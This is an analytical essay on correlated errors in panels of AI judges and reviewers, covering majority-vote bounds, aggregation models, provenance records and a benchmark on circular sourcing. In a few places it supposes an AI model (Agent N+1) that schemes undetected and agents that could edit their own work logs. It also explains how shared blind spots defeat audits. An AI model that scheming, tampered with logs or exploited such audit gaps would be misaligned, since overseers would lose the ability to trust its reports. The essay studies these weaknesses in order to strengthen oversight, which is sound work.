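If you know only the error rate and the mean correlation, you can't calculate how often a majority will be wrong, but you can calculate an upper limit. Cantelli's inequality says that a quantity with variance *V* exceeds its mean by *t* or more with probability at most *V*/(*V* + *t*²). The share of wrong verdicts has mean *e*, and the majority is wrong when the share is above one half, so *t* is ½ − *e*. For a very large panel *V* approaches *re*(1 − *e*), and the limit becomes

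$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \leq \frac{r\,e(1-e)}{r\,e(1-e) + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-e\right)^2}$$

Political scientists and computer scientists both have versions of this result. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) gives a theorem of the same form, which Krishna Ladha proved for dependent voters in 1992. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen et al., 2020) derives one for combinations of machine-learning classifiers.

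The August 2026 forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* applied Cantelli's inequality to a debate protocol that relies on majority votes. It concludes that, for any given error rate *e* and correlation *r*, the worst case is a blind spot that makes every verdict wrong at once. The inequality applies, but this conclusion is mistaken. If *e* is 10% and *r* is 1, all the verdicts are identical and the majority is wrong exactly 10% of the time, whereas Cantelli's upper limit is 36%.

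A majority vote fails once slightly more than half the judges are wrong. For a given error rate and correlation, the worst case is therefore a shared problem that misleads just over half the judges at a time, because it can occur more often than one that misleads them all. With the same correlation of 1/11 as before, a shared problem could arise on 4.9% of questions and make each judge wrong with probability just over one half, while each judge is wrong about 8% of the time on all other questions. Every judge would still have an error rate of 10%, but the majority of a very large panel would be wrong 4.9% of the time instead of 1%.

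This construction works only up to a certain correlation, because the error rate on the other questions can't fall below zero. The limit is *r* ≤ (½ − *e*)/(1 − *e*), or about 0.44 when *e* is 10%. At that limit the majority is wrong 20% of the time. It can't do worse, because at least half the verdicts are wrong whenever the majority is, so its error rate is at most twice the average judge's, as Masegosa and colleagues show. For higher correlations, the true worst case for a large panel is 3*e* − 2*e*² − 2*re*(1 − *e*), which follows from a sharper bound by Boros and Prékopa that Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) set out in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*.

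For a very large panel of judges who are each wrong 10% of the time, the results are:

| Error correlation | Effective number | Majority error if the blind spot misleads everyone | Worst possible majority error | Cantelli's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.3% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 7.2% | 15.4% | 28.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 36% |

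Real panels may lie between the third and fourth columns. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) assume that a normally distributed common factor, such as the difficulty of the question, makes all the models more or less likely to err. They prove that the error rate then has a floor above zero however many models vote, even with the best rule for combining their answers. For models that are wrong 10% of the time with an error correlation of about 0.25, their formula puts the floor at 3.5%. A blind spot that misled every model would give 2.7% at that correlation, and the worst case is 12.3%.

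Cantelli's limit is therefore safe to use, and for modest correlations no better limit is available without more information. But it can greatly understate a panel's reliability. Arrhenius and Markström describe a panel in which just over half the members are right on every question, though not always the same members. The majority is never wrong, but the reliability that Ladha's theorem guarantees falls to zero as the panel grows.

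### Errors that are independent only in pairs

The calculations so far use correlations between pairs of judges, so they miss dependence like that in the coin-toss example. Consider three judges who are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, any two of them would both be wrong on 10 questions, and all three on just one. The right-hand column shows another way for the errors to fall:

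| Out of 1,000 questions | Fully independent | Independent only in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 720 |
| Exactly one wrong | 243 | 270 |
| Exactly two wrong | 27 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 10 |

In the right-hand column, each judge is still wrong on 100 questions and each pair is wrong together on 10, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But whenever two judges are wrong, the third is too, so the third catches none of the mistakes the other two share. Someone who acts only when all three agree would accept a wrong answer ten times as often as one would expect from the individual error rates.

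A majority vote among the three would be wrong less often, on 10 questions instead of 28. With nine judges, a majority vote can be wrong far more often than it would be under independence. Suppose that no judge is wrong on 24.4% of questions, exactly one is wrong on 72%, and exactly five are wrong on 3.6%, with the wrong judges chosen at random each time. Each judge is again wrong 10% of the time, and each pair is wrong together 1% of the time, as independence predicts. An auditor who calculated all 36 pairwise correlations would find that every one is zero, yet the majority would be wrong 3.6% of the time, forty times the rate for independent judges. According to the Boros–Prékopa bound, this is the highest rate that pairwise independence allows here, and Ramachandra and Natarajan show that the bound is exact when all the judges have the same error rate.

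Exact cancellation like this is probably rare in real workflows, and it does less harm in large panels. If every pair of judges is independent, the variance of the share of wrong verdicts still shrinks as the panel grows, and with 101 judges the majority can be wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. The more practical worry is a pairwise correlation too small to notice. In an audit of 200 questions, two judges with the 1% blind spot would both be wrong on 3.6 questions on average, compared with 2 if they were independent, and the audit could easily miss the difference.

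### Discounting everything that AI agents write

Some readers of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues doubt that any of this would mislead people in practice. People who delegate work usually trust the results less than their own. They will know that some AI-made research is poor, even if they can't tell which, so each paper will change their minds less. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity. A million AI-made papers might persuade people only as much as a few thousand by human researchers would, and leave their beliefs mostly unchanged.

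This reasonably describes how people treat a single paper. But if a cautious reader cuts each paper's likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5 and then multiplies, ten papers still come to 58, more than ten times the correct figure of 5, and forty come to over eleven million. The product passes the ceiling at the fourth paper. Treating a million papers as a thousand doesn't help either, because a thousand independent ratios of 3 multiply to a number with 478 digits.

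No fixed discount can work, because the right one depends on how many papers share the assumption. To arrive at 5, the reader would have to count each paper as 1.17 if there were ten and as 1.04 if there were forty. Counting each paper as 1.5 also greatly undervalues independent evidence. Ten papers with independent errors would deserve 59,049, but this reader would give them the same 58.

The objection is stronger if people discount the whole body of work instead of each paper. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that the papers share a fatal flaw is right not to let any number of them shift the odds by more than a factor of 5. Readers may do something like this without calculating, but how many do is an empirical question. The limit should apply only to papers that share the flaw, though. A reader who applies it to everything that AI agents write would wrongly ignore an eleventh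 paper whose method doesn't depend on the persona selection model.

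## Finding dependence in the pattern of verdicts

If you know the correct answers to a set of questions, you can measure dependence directly by checking whether the judges get the same ones wrong. Otherwise, you have only the pattern of their agreement, and you have to assume something about the judges to infer anything from it.

### Nine judges marked against people

Kohli tested a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three datasets, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as the correct answer.

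Kohli calculated the error correlation for each of the 36 pairs of judges. On the main dataset, MNLI, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 with a mean of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Judges also err together because some items are harder than others. To allow for this, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators had disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among the items in each group. Shuffling preserves each judge's error rate within a group but breaks every other link between the judges' errors. Over 10,000 shuffles, the mean correlation averaged 0.06 and never reached 0.391. An item can be hard for models without being hard for people, and this test would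 count the resulting shared errors as dependence, but they have the same effect on someone relying on the panel.

Kohli used a simulation to show how much the dependence lowers the majority's accuracy. Kohli estimated how often each judge gives each label, depending on the correct label and the difficulty group, and then drew nine votes independently at those rates, 10,000 times for every item. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time and the real majority 72.0%, a gap of 22 percentage points. On the other datasets the gaps were 14.0 and 7.6 points.

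When all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI items, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases, but it was wrong about once in 11. The panel was hardly more accurate than its best member, which scored 71.8% alone. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

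Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset that people disagreed about most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain all of the dependence, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the hundred human labels for each item. These panels had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, which suggests that people's errors are much less alike than models'. But the comparison favours people, because the answer key is the most common human answer. If most people misread an item in the same way, their mistake counts as correct and any model that reads the item properly counts as wrong.

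Changing the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the models' answers made almost no difference to the mean correlation between judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, since the two models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

### Larger panels and other tasks

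Later work has mostly found the same thing. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three tasks and got an effective number of only 1.97 to 2.23. A different panel of 32, which judged whether comments were toxic, had an effective number of 1.68.

These figures come from scoring each verdict as right or wrong. Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel's votes reproduced the spread of human opinion on each item, and by that standard the 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn people. A panel's effective size therefore depends partly on what it is used for.

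*SynthAVE* (2026) reports 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online products, and the panel beat every one of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate and the best single model was 90.5% accurate, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Whether to prefer a panel to its best member therefore seems to depend on the task, and you need an answer key to know which member is best.

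Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model in a panel is wrong on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicts 2.3%, or about eight problems. But 17 is a small number of cases, and errors in the answer key would also make all the models appear wrong together.

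### Which models make the same mistakes

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 of the models and four options per question, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

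Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the architectures are public. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they could, architecture. So replacing weak judges with strong ones reduces errors but can make the remaining ones more alike.

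This affects models that judge other models. If a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it accepts wrong answers that match and rejects right answers that don't. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of this similarity, because two accurate models agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that one would expect by chance:

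$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed rate of agreement, calculated from the probability that each model gives to each option. The expected rate, *c*<sub>exp</sub>, is for two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 65.3%. If they agree on 76% of the questions, κ is 0.31. κ is 0 when the models agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 when they always agree.

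Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, errors also became more alike as capability rose. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

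Choosing a dissimilar judge helps only if it is also accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time, which is their rate of false agreement. Replacing one with an equally accurate judge from another model family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and false agreement to 8.2%. But if the new judge accepts 25% of false claims, false agreement is 9.5%, which removes almost all the benefit. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal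 activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation by about as much as in this example, but false agreement fell slightly with one reading method and rose slightly with another.

### What a shared mistake reveals about copying

A shared wrong answer is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared right answer, because a question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. In 2009 Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava used this idea to detect copying among conflicting data sources.

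Take two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and suppose that a copier takes the other's answer half the time and otherwise works independently:

| What you observe | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 64% | 72% | 1.1 |
| Same wrong answer | 1.3% | 10.7% | 8 |
| Different answers | 34.7% | 17.3% | 0.5 |

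It would take about 18 shared right answers to give as much evidence of copying as one shared wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions on the Helm leaderboard, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The companies had not announced any connection between the models. This is hard to explain unless the models have a common origin or the leaderboard recorded one model's answers twice.

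A shared wrong answer is weaker evidence when one wrong option is especially tempting. On the questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If independent models did that in the example above, the likelihood ratio for a shared wrong answer would fall from 8 to 3.4. This matters for judging whether two models have a common origin, but not for deciding how far to trust their agreement, because a mistake that every judge makes does the same harm whether it was tempting or copied.

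You also need to know which answers are wrong. Dong and her colleagues estimated the true values and the copying together, by repeatedly discounting likely copies and then reconsidering which values were true. This can fail if most sources have copied the same false value, because that value will look true from the start and sharing it will barely count as evidence of copying.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

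In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating judges' error rates without an answer key. To apply it to reviewers who pass or fail papers:

1. Guess the probability that each paper is sound, for example from the share of reviewers who passed it.
2. Treating these probabilities as correct, estimate how often each reviewer passes sound papers and how often they pass flawed ones.
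3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each paper is sound. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

If reviewer *j* passes sound papers at rate *s*<sub>j</sub> and flawed ones at rate *f*<sub>j</sub>, the calculation in step 3 is

$$\text{odds of sound} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_{\text{passes}} \frac{s_j}{f_j} \times \prod_{\text{fails}} \frac{1-s_j}{1-f_j}$$

For the reviewer who passes 90% of sound papers and 30% of flawed ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 3, and a fail divides them by 7. Multiplying the reviewers' likelihood ratios together is justified only if their verdicts are independent given whether the paper is sound or flawed.

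It may seem surprising that agreement can reveal accuracy at all. Suppose that half the papers are sound, and that reviewers A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on sound and flawed papers alike. If their errors are independent, A and B agree on 74% of papers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Someone who sees only these three figures can work backwards. If *a* is A's accuracy, independence implies that

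$$(2a-1)^2 = \frac{(2 \times 0.74 - 1)(2 \times 0.66 - 1)}{2 \times 0.62 - 1} = 0.64$$

so *a* is 90%. (It could also be 10%, with everyone else's accuracy reversed, so you have to assume that most reviewers do better than chance.)

Now suppose that A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C share blind spots and always give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. A agrees with each of them on 66% of papers, and they agree with each other on 100%. The same calculation puts the accuracy of B and C at 100% and that of A at 66%. These estimates fit the verdicts perfectly but rank the best reviewer last. The final probabilities then give B and C's verdict a 100% chance of being right, although it is wrong on 30% of papers.

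Real judges are rarely identical, but the Dawid–Skene method still sometimes does worse than a majority vote. Kohli found that it lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop on two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, from about 70% with a majority vote to 55%. On a dataset of summaries, however, the method reached 70.5% and a majority vote 60.0%, so its assumption is not always harmful.

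### Putting the dependence into the model

One remedy is to include the ties between judges in the statistical model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets. Let *v*<sub>j</sub> be 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 otherwise. When the correct answer is *y*, the probability of a pattern of votes is

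$$P(\text{votes} \mid y) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{j} b_{j,y}\, v_j + \sum_{j<k} t_{jk,y}\, v_j v_k\Bigr)$$

The number *b*<sub>j,y</sub> measures how inclined judge *j* is to vote yes, and *t*<sub>jk,y</sub> measures how strongly judges *j* and *k* tend to vote yes together. If every *t* is zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

If the ties between judges are the same whatever the correct answer is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that allow for redundancy. If the ties depend on the answer, the pattern of agreement is also evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which each judge votes yes half the time whatever the answer, so a single vote gives no information. But the judges lean strongly one way or the other as a group when the answer is yes, and split about evenly when it is no. With enough judges, the size of the majority therefore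 reveals the answer almost perfectly, while any rule that assumes independence gets no information from the votes.

Assuming independence can reverse the conclusion even with three judges. In one constructed example, a pattern of votes implies a 96.8% probability of yes if you multiply the judges' separate likelihood ratios, but 3.8% if you account for dependence between the judges. That pattern appears less than 0.5% of the time whichever answer is correct, so the example shows that the error can be large but not that it is common.

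They also tested their models on the votes of six language models, without using the correct answers to fit them:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model with the same ties for both answers | Ising model with different ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

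The improvement over a majority vote is large, especially on the first task, where the number of errors halves.

More flexible models need more judges. The yes-or-no votes of three judges can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. With three judges, the Dawid–Skene method has seven unknowns: two rates for each judge, and the share of items whose answer is yes. The Ising model with different ties has 13, so three judges' votes would fit many different settings equally well, including some that give opposite answers. By this count, the model needs at least five judges, and even then a unique solution isn't guaranteed. The theorems of Balasubramanian and colleagues assume the correct settings are already known, and don't establish when the fitting procedure will find them.

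A latent-factor model describes dependence more simply. It assumes that a few hidden variables influence all the judges. Once you fix the correct answer and the hidden variables, the judges are independent, as the jurors were once you knew about the weather. *VoirDire* (2026) objects that Ising models don't explicitly account for influences that judges share. Ising models can still partly capture these influences, since Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a weak hidden factor produces nearly the same votes as an Ising model with a particular pattern of ties between judges. If the factor is strong, the approximation can fail.

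### Telling quality from a shared bias

CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, infers hidden variables from judges' scores. Suppose 15 models rate a thousand answers. Their scores rise and fall together partly because some answers are better than others, and partly because the judges all react to something irrelevant, such as length. CARE separates the correlations into direct ties between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many of them, and then has to identify which factor is quality.

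By default, CARE treats the factor behind the strongest shared variation as quality. Zhao and colleagues argue that quality usually affects all judges, while biases are weaker or affect only some of them. But if length influenced every judge more than quality did, CARE would treat length as quality and try to remove the effect of quality as a bias. The researchers suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the default may be wrong.

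The mathematical guarantees also depend on strong conditions. For numerical scores, the factors must be independent of one another, differ in strength and affect the judges in orthogonal patterns. Orthogonal means that the products of each judge's sensitivity to quality and sensitivity to the bias sum to zero. They can't sum to exactly zero if quality and the bias both raise every judge's scores, because every product is then positive. The method tolerates small departures from orthogonality, but a bias that affects every judge in the same direction may cause a large departure. Another version, for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, needs three groups of judges that are independent once quality and the bias are fixed.

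On 12 benchmarks, with 11 to 20 fairly small models as judges, CARE usually beat the alternatives. Its best reported result is an error 26.8% lower than that of a majority vote, but a simple average of the scores also did much better than the vote on that dataset, and CARE improved on the average by only 9%. CARE's two versions can also give very different results. On one preference dataset, the version for numerical scores was right 54% of the time, the other version 70%, and a majority vote 63%. Someone without an answer key would not know which version to use.

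The hidden factors can be informative even if you don't use the combined scores. When Zhao and colleagues applied CARE to reviews of machine-learning papers, the first factor it classed as a bias correlated with review length (0.49). A person can check whether length should matter, which is easier than noticing the bias without a hint.

### How much better combining can recover

Kohli is pessimistic about all such methods. The real panel did much worse than the simulated independent one, but the stable methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap. These were Dawid–Skene and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy, which Kohli estimated from the correct answers. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another.

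Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges' errors and that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from an effective number of about 2.2. This is too strong as a general claim. The effective number measures how much an equally weighted average varies, but the pattern of votes can contain information that no average captures, as the case of the evenly split judges shows. Kohli also didn't test an Ising model or CARE, so the 11% is little evidence of how well they would do.

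Their gains aren't directly comparable with the 11%, because they come from different judges and tasks and are improvements over other voting rules rather than shares of a gap. The main comparisons also leave out the best single judge, which beat every combination Kohli tried on three of four datasets. Running these methods on Kohli's votes would settle much of the disagreement. For now, modelling dependence can probably correct a good deal of the harm from biases that affect judges unequally, but much less of the harm from errors they all make.

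When an answer key is available, changing the panel may be a better use of effort. Li and colleagues started with their five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with less accurate judges that made different errors. The panel's accuracy rose in every case, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and its errors became more varied. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains might be smaller on new items.

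### Errors that leave no disagreement

Contradictions can prove that judges share errors even when nobody knows the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two judges each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. Such shared contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

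The verdicts alone can't show when both judges have accepted the false claim in a pair and rejected the true one. Suppose two judges consider 100 pairs, each containing one true claim and one false claim. On 6 pairs, both judges accept both claims, so they agree on a false one. On 85 others, they accept the same single claim, which could be true or false. Gorbett and colleagues prove that these verdicts are compatible with any rate of false agreement from 6% to 91%. To narrow this range, you need to know some of the correct answers or make an assumption about the judges.

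The ten papers about Agent N+1 are an especially bad case. If the persona selection model is false, all ten reviewers may consistently accept that Agent N+1 is not scheming and reject that it is. They wouldn't contradict themselves or one another, and the Dawid–Skene method would rate them all as excellent. The pattern of their verdicts would be the same if all ten were right.

There is also too little data. Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized only after every judge had assessed 200 to 300 items, and the tasks were all classifications or choices between two answers. Ten papers about one model all bear on a single question whose answer is unknown. To estimate how often such papers are wrong together, you would need the same kind of research on many models already known to be either scheming or not scheming. Even then, the judgments would be far less uniform than labels for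 pairs of sentences.

Correlations measured in one setting may not apply in another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agents' work that it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. Correlations have the same problem because a shared assumption causes correlated errors only when it is false.

Before 2008, for example, banks and rating agencies estimated the chance that many American mortgage borrowers would default together, relying heavily on data from years when house prices rose across most of the country. In those years people mostly defaulted for individual reasons, such as illness or losing a job, so defaults looked only weakly related. When prices fell nationwide, large numbers of borrowers defaulted at once, and securities that had seemed very safe lost much of their value.

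An audit of AI research could mislead in the same way. Suppose the persona selection model was true of Agent N and earlier models, and developers checked hundreds of papers about them. The errors in those papers might be almost independent, because the assumption the papers shared never failed. If it first failed with Agent N+1, all ten papers could be wrong together, and developers would have had no warning from the audit.

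## Tracing claims back to their sources

Finding dependence in the pattern of verdicts takes hundreds of questions. A record of where claims came from can sometimes reveal dependence for a single claim, by showing that two apparently separate sources both relied on a third. This is especially useful against circular reporting, in which several seemingly independent sources all got a claim from the same place.

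US intelligence agencies made a similar mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because of information that it was producing them in mobile laboratories. No such laboratories existed. According to the *Case Study* that the presidential WMD Commission published in 2005, virtually all the information about them came from one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

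A foreign intelligence service interviewed Curveball and passed the results to the US Defense Department, which sent other agencies almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agencies then attributed their judgment to "multiple sensitive sources". Three other people had also described mobile facilities, in one report each, so the reporting was not purely circular, but all three proved problematic too. One later retracted his statement. Officials had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

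The WMD Commission points out that a steady stream of daily reports on one topic can seem to confirm one another, even if they all come from the same source. Insiders could be misled too. When a foreign official told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, the chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other sources.

### What a provenance record holds

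To avoid such mistakes, people need to be able to trace a conclusion back to its sources, and to trace a discredited source forward to everything that relied on it. A provenance record, which shows what sources, steps and agents an output came from, makes both possible. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a general format for such records, called PROV. (W3C is an organisation that develops standards for the web.)

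PROV describes entities, activities and agents, and the links between them. An entity is anything whose origin you might want to record, such as a dataset, a chart or a web page. An activity, such as running an analysis, happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or software, including an AI agent. A PROV record can show, for example, that an activity used one dataset and generated another, that a chart derives from a dataset, or that a person acted on behalf of a company.

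W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who thinks she has found an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. From the chart's provenance record, she learns that Derek, who works for a chart company, combined a government dataset with a list of regions and drew the chart from the result. She can then check whether the error came from the dataset, Derek's grouping of the data or his drawing.

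In diagrams of PROV records, arrows point from an output back to what it came from. Suppose two AI agents each write a report stating that a monitoring program catches 95% of attempted sabotage. Their sources are:

- Agent A's report → review article → experiment log
- Agent B's report → company summary → experiment log

One reviewer checks Agent A's report against the review article, another checks Agent B's report against the company summary, and both reports pass. The two reports cite different documents, and neither reviewer has made a mistake. But following the arrows from each report back to a source with no earlier source leads to the same log. The reports show that two agents copied the figure correctly, but only one experiment supports the figure itself. If someone later finds a fault in that experiment, they can follow the arrows in the opposite direction to find every document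 that needs correcting.

Tracing documents is not enough. Suppose Agent B's figure came from a second experiment with its own log, but the same faulty program counted the sabotage attempts in both experiments. Someone who looked only at documents would find two separate origins. PROV also covers activities and what they used, so a detailed record would show that both counts depended on one program.

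However, a shared ancestor may be harmless. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint while working on a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from that paint. PROV has no rule for deciding when one thing derives from another, so whoever makes the record has to find that out some other way.

### What a log leaves out

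Records of AI agents' work have the same difficulty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on such records and distinguished links by how they got into the record. Applied to Agent B, the main kinds are:

| Kind of link | Where it comes from | Example | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | The software that runs the agent | Agent B opened the company summary | The summary may have made no difference |
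| Declared | The agent itself | Agent B cited the summary for its figure | Agent B may not have used it, or it may not support the figure |
| Inferred | A person or model, usually afterwards | Agent B would have given another figure without the summary | The inference may be mistaken |

Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest kind. A model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on something stored in its memory without mentioning it. Its written reasoning has the same weakness, because it is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind its answer.

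Observed links are more reliable, but they don't prove that one agent influenced another. A log can record that one agent sent a message and that another then wrote a conclusion, but the second agent may have ignored the message. To establish that the conclusion would have been different without the message, someone would have to test it, for example by removing the message and running the workflow again.

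Tracing a conclusion also requires distinguishing what influenced it from what supports it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause the agent to act without giving it a good reason to. Influence matters for detecting dependence even where there is no support, because two agents misled by the same false web page will tend to make the same mistake, whether or not either cited the page.

A log of what each agent read can help narrow down why two agents agree. If the log is complete and shows that they read nothing in common, and their sources have no common origin, then a shared document can't explain the agreement. If they read some of the same documents, those are the ones to investigate. In either case, they could agree because of something both learned in training, which wouldn't appear in the log.

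People also have to be able to trust the record. Wang and colleagues found that none of the descriptions of the provenance and monitoring systems they compared reported any protection against later changes to the record. An outside auditor would therefore have to trust whoever held the record. This would be especially concerning if copies of Agent N researched Agent N+1 and could edit the logs of their own work.

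### Whether models notice a shared origin

A good record of sources is of little use if whoever combines the claims ignores it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether language models detect that several pages all depend on one weak source. In one scenario, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of the town of Veramoor, but the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer was guessing.

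All 100 of these scenarios use invented people, places and things so that the models couldn't already know the answers. Each model read five pages and answered a question about the claim. The pages' citations formed a single chain, a star in which every page cited the origin directly, or two chains that looked separate but met at one origin, like the sources of the two reports above. Jiao and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it presented the claim as an established fact.

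A model could do well on this test by doubting everything. Matched controls for 96 of the scenarios check for this. In each control, at least two independent primary records support the same claim.

Some models may have avoided mistakes because the origin was obviously poor, and not because the pages shared it. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote another 100 pairs of scenarios in which all the pages had the same neutral style. The two versions in each pair differed only in two citations, which made the pages depend on either one origin or two. The table shows how often each model called the claim established in each test:

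| Model | Weak origin | Matched control | Only links vary: one origin | Only links vary: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
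| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

In the first test, seven models presented 29% to 96% of the weak claims as established, while the other five did so for at most 5%. Those five also accepted most of the controls, so their low rates weren't just due to caution. The seven weaker models could follow a clear warning. When one page stated that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model presented more than 4% of the claims as established.

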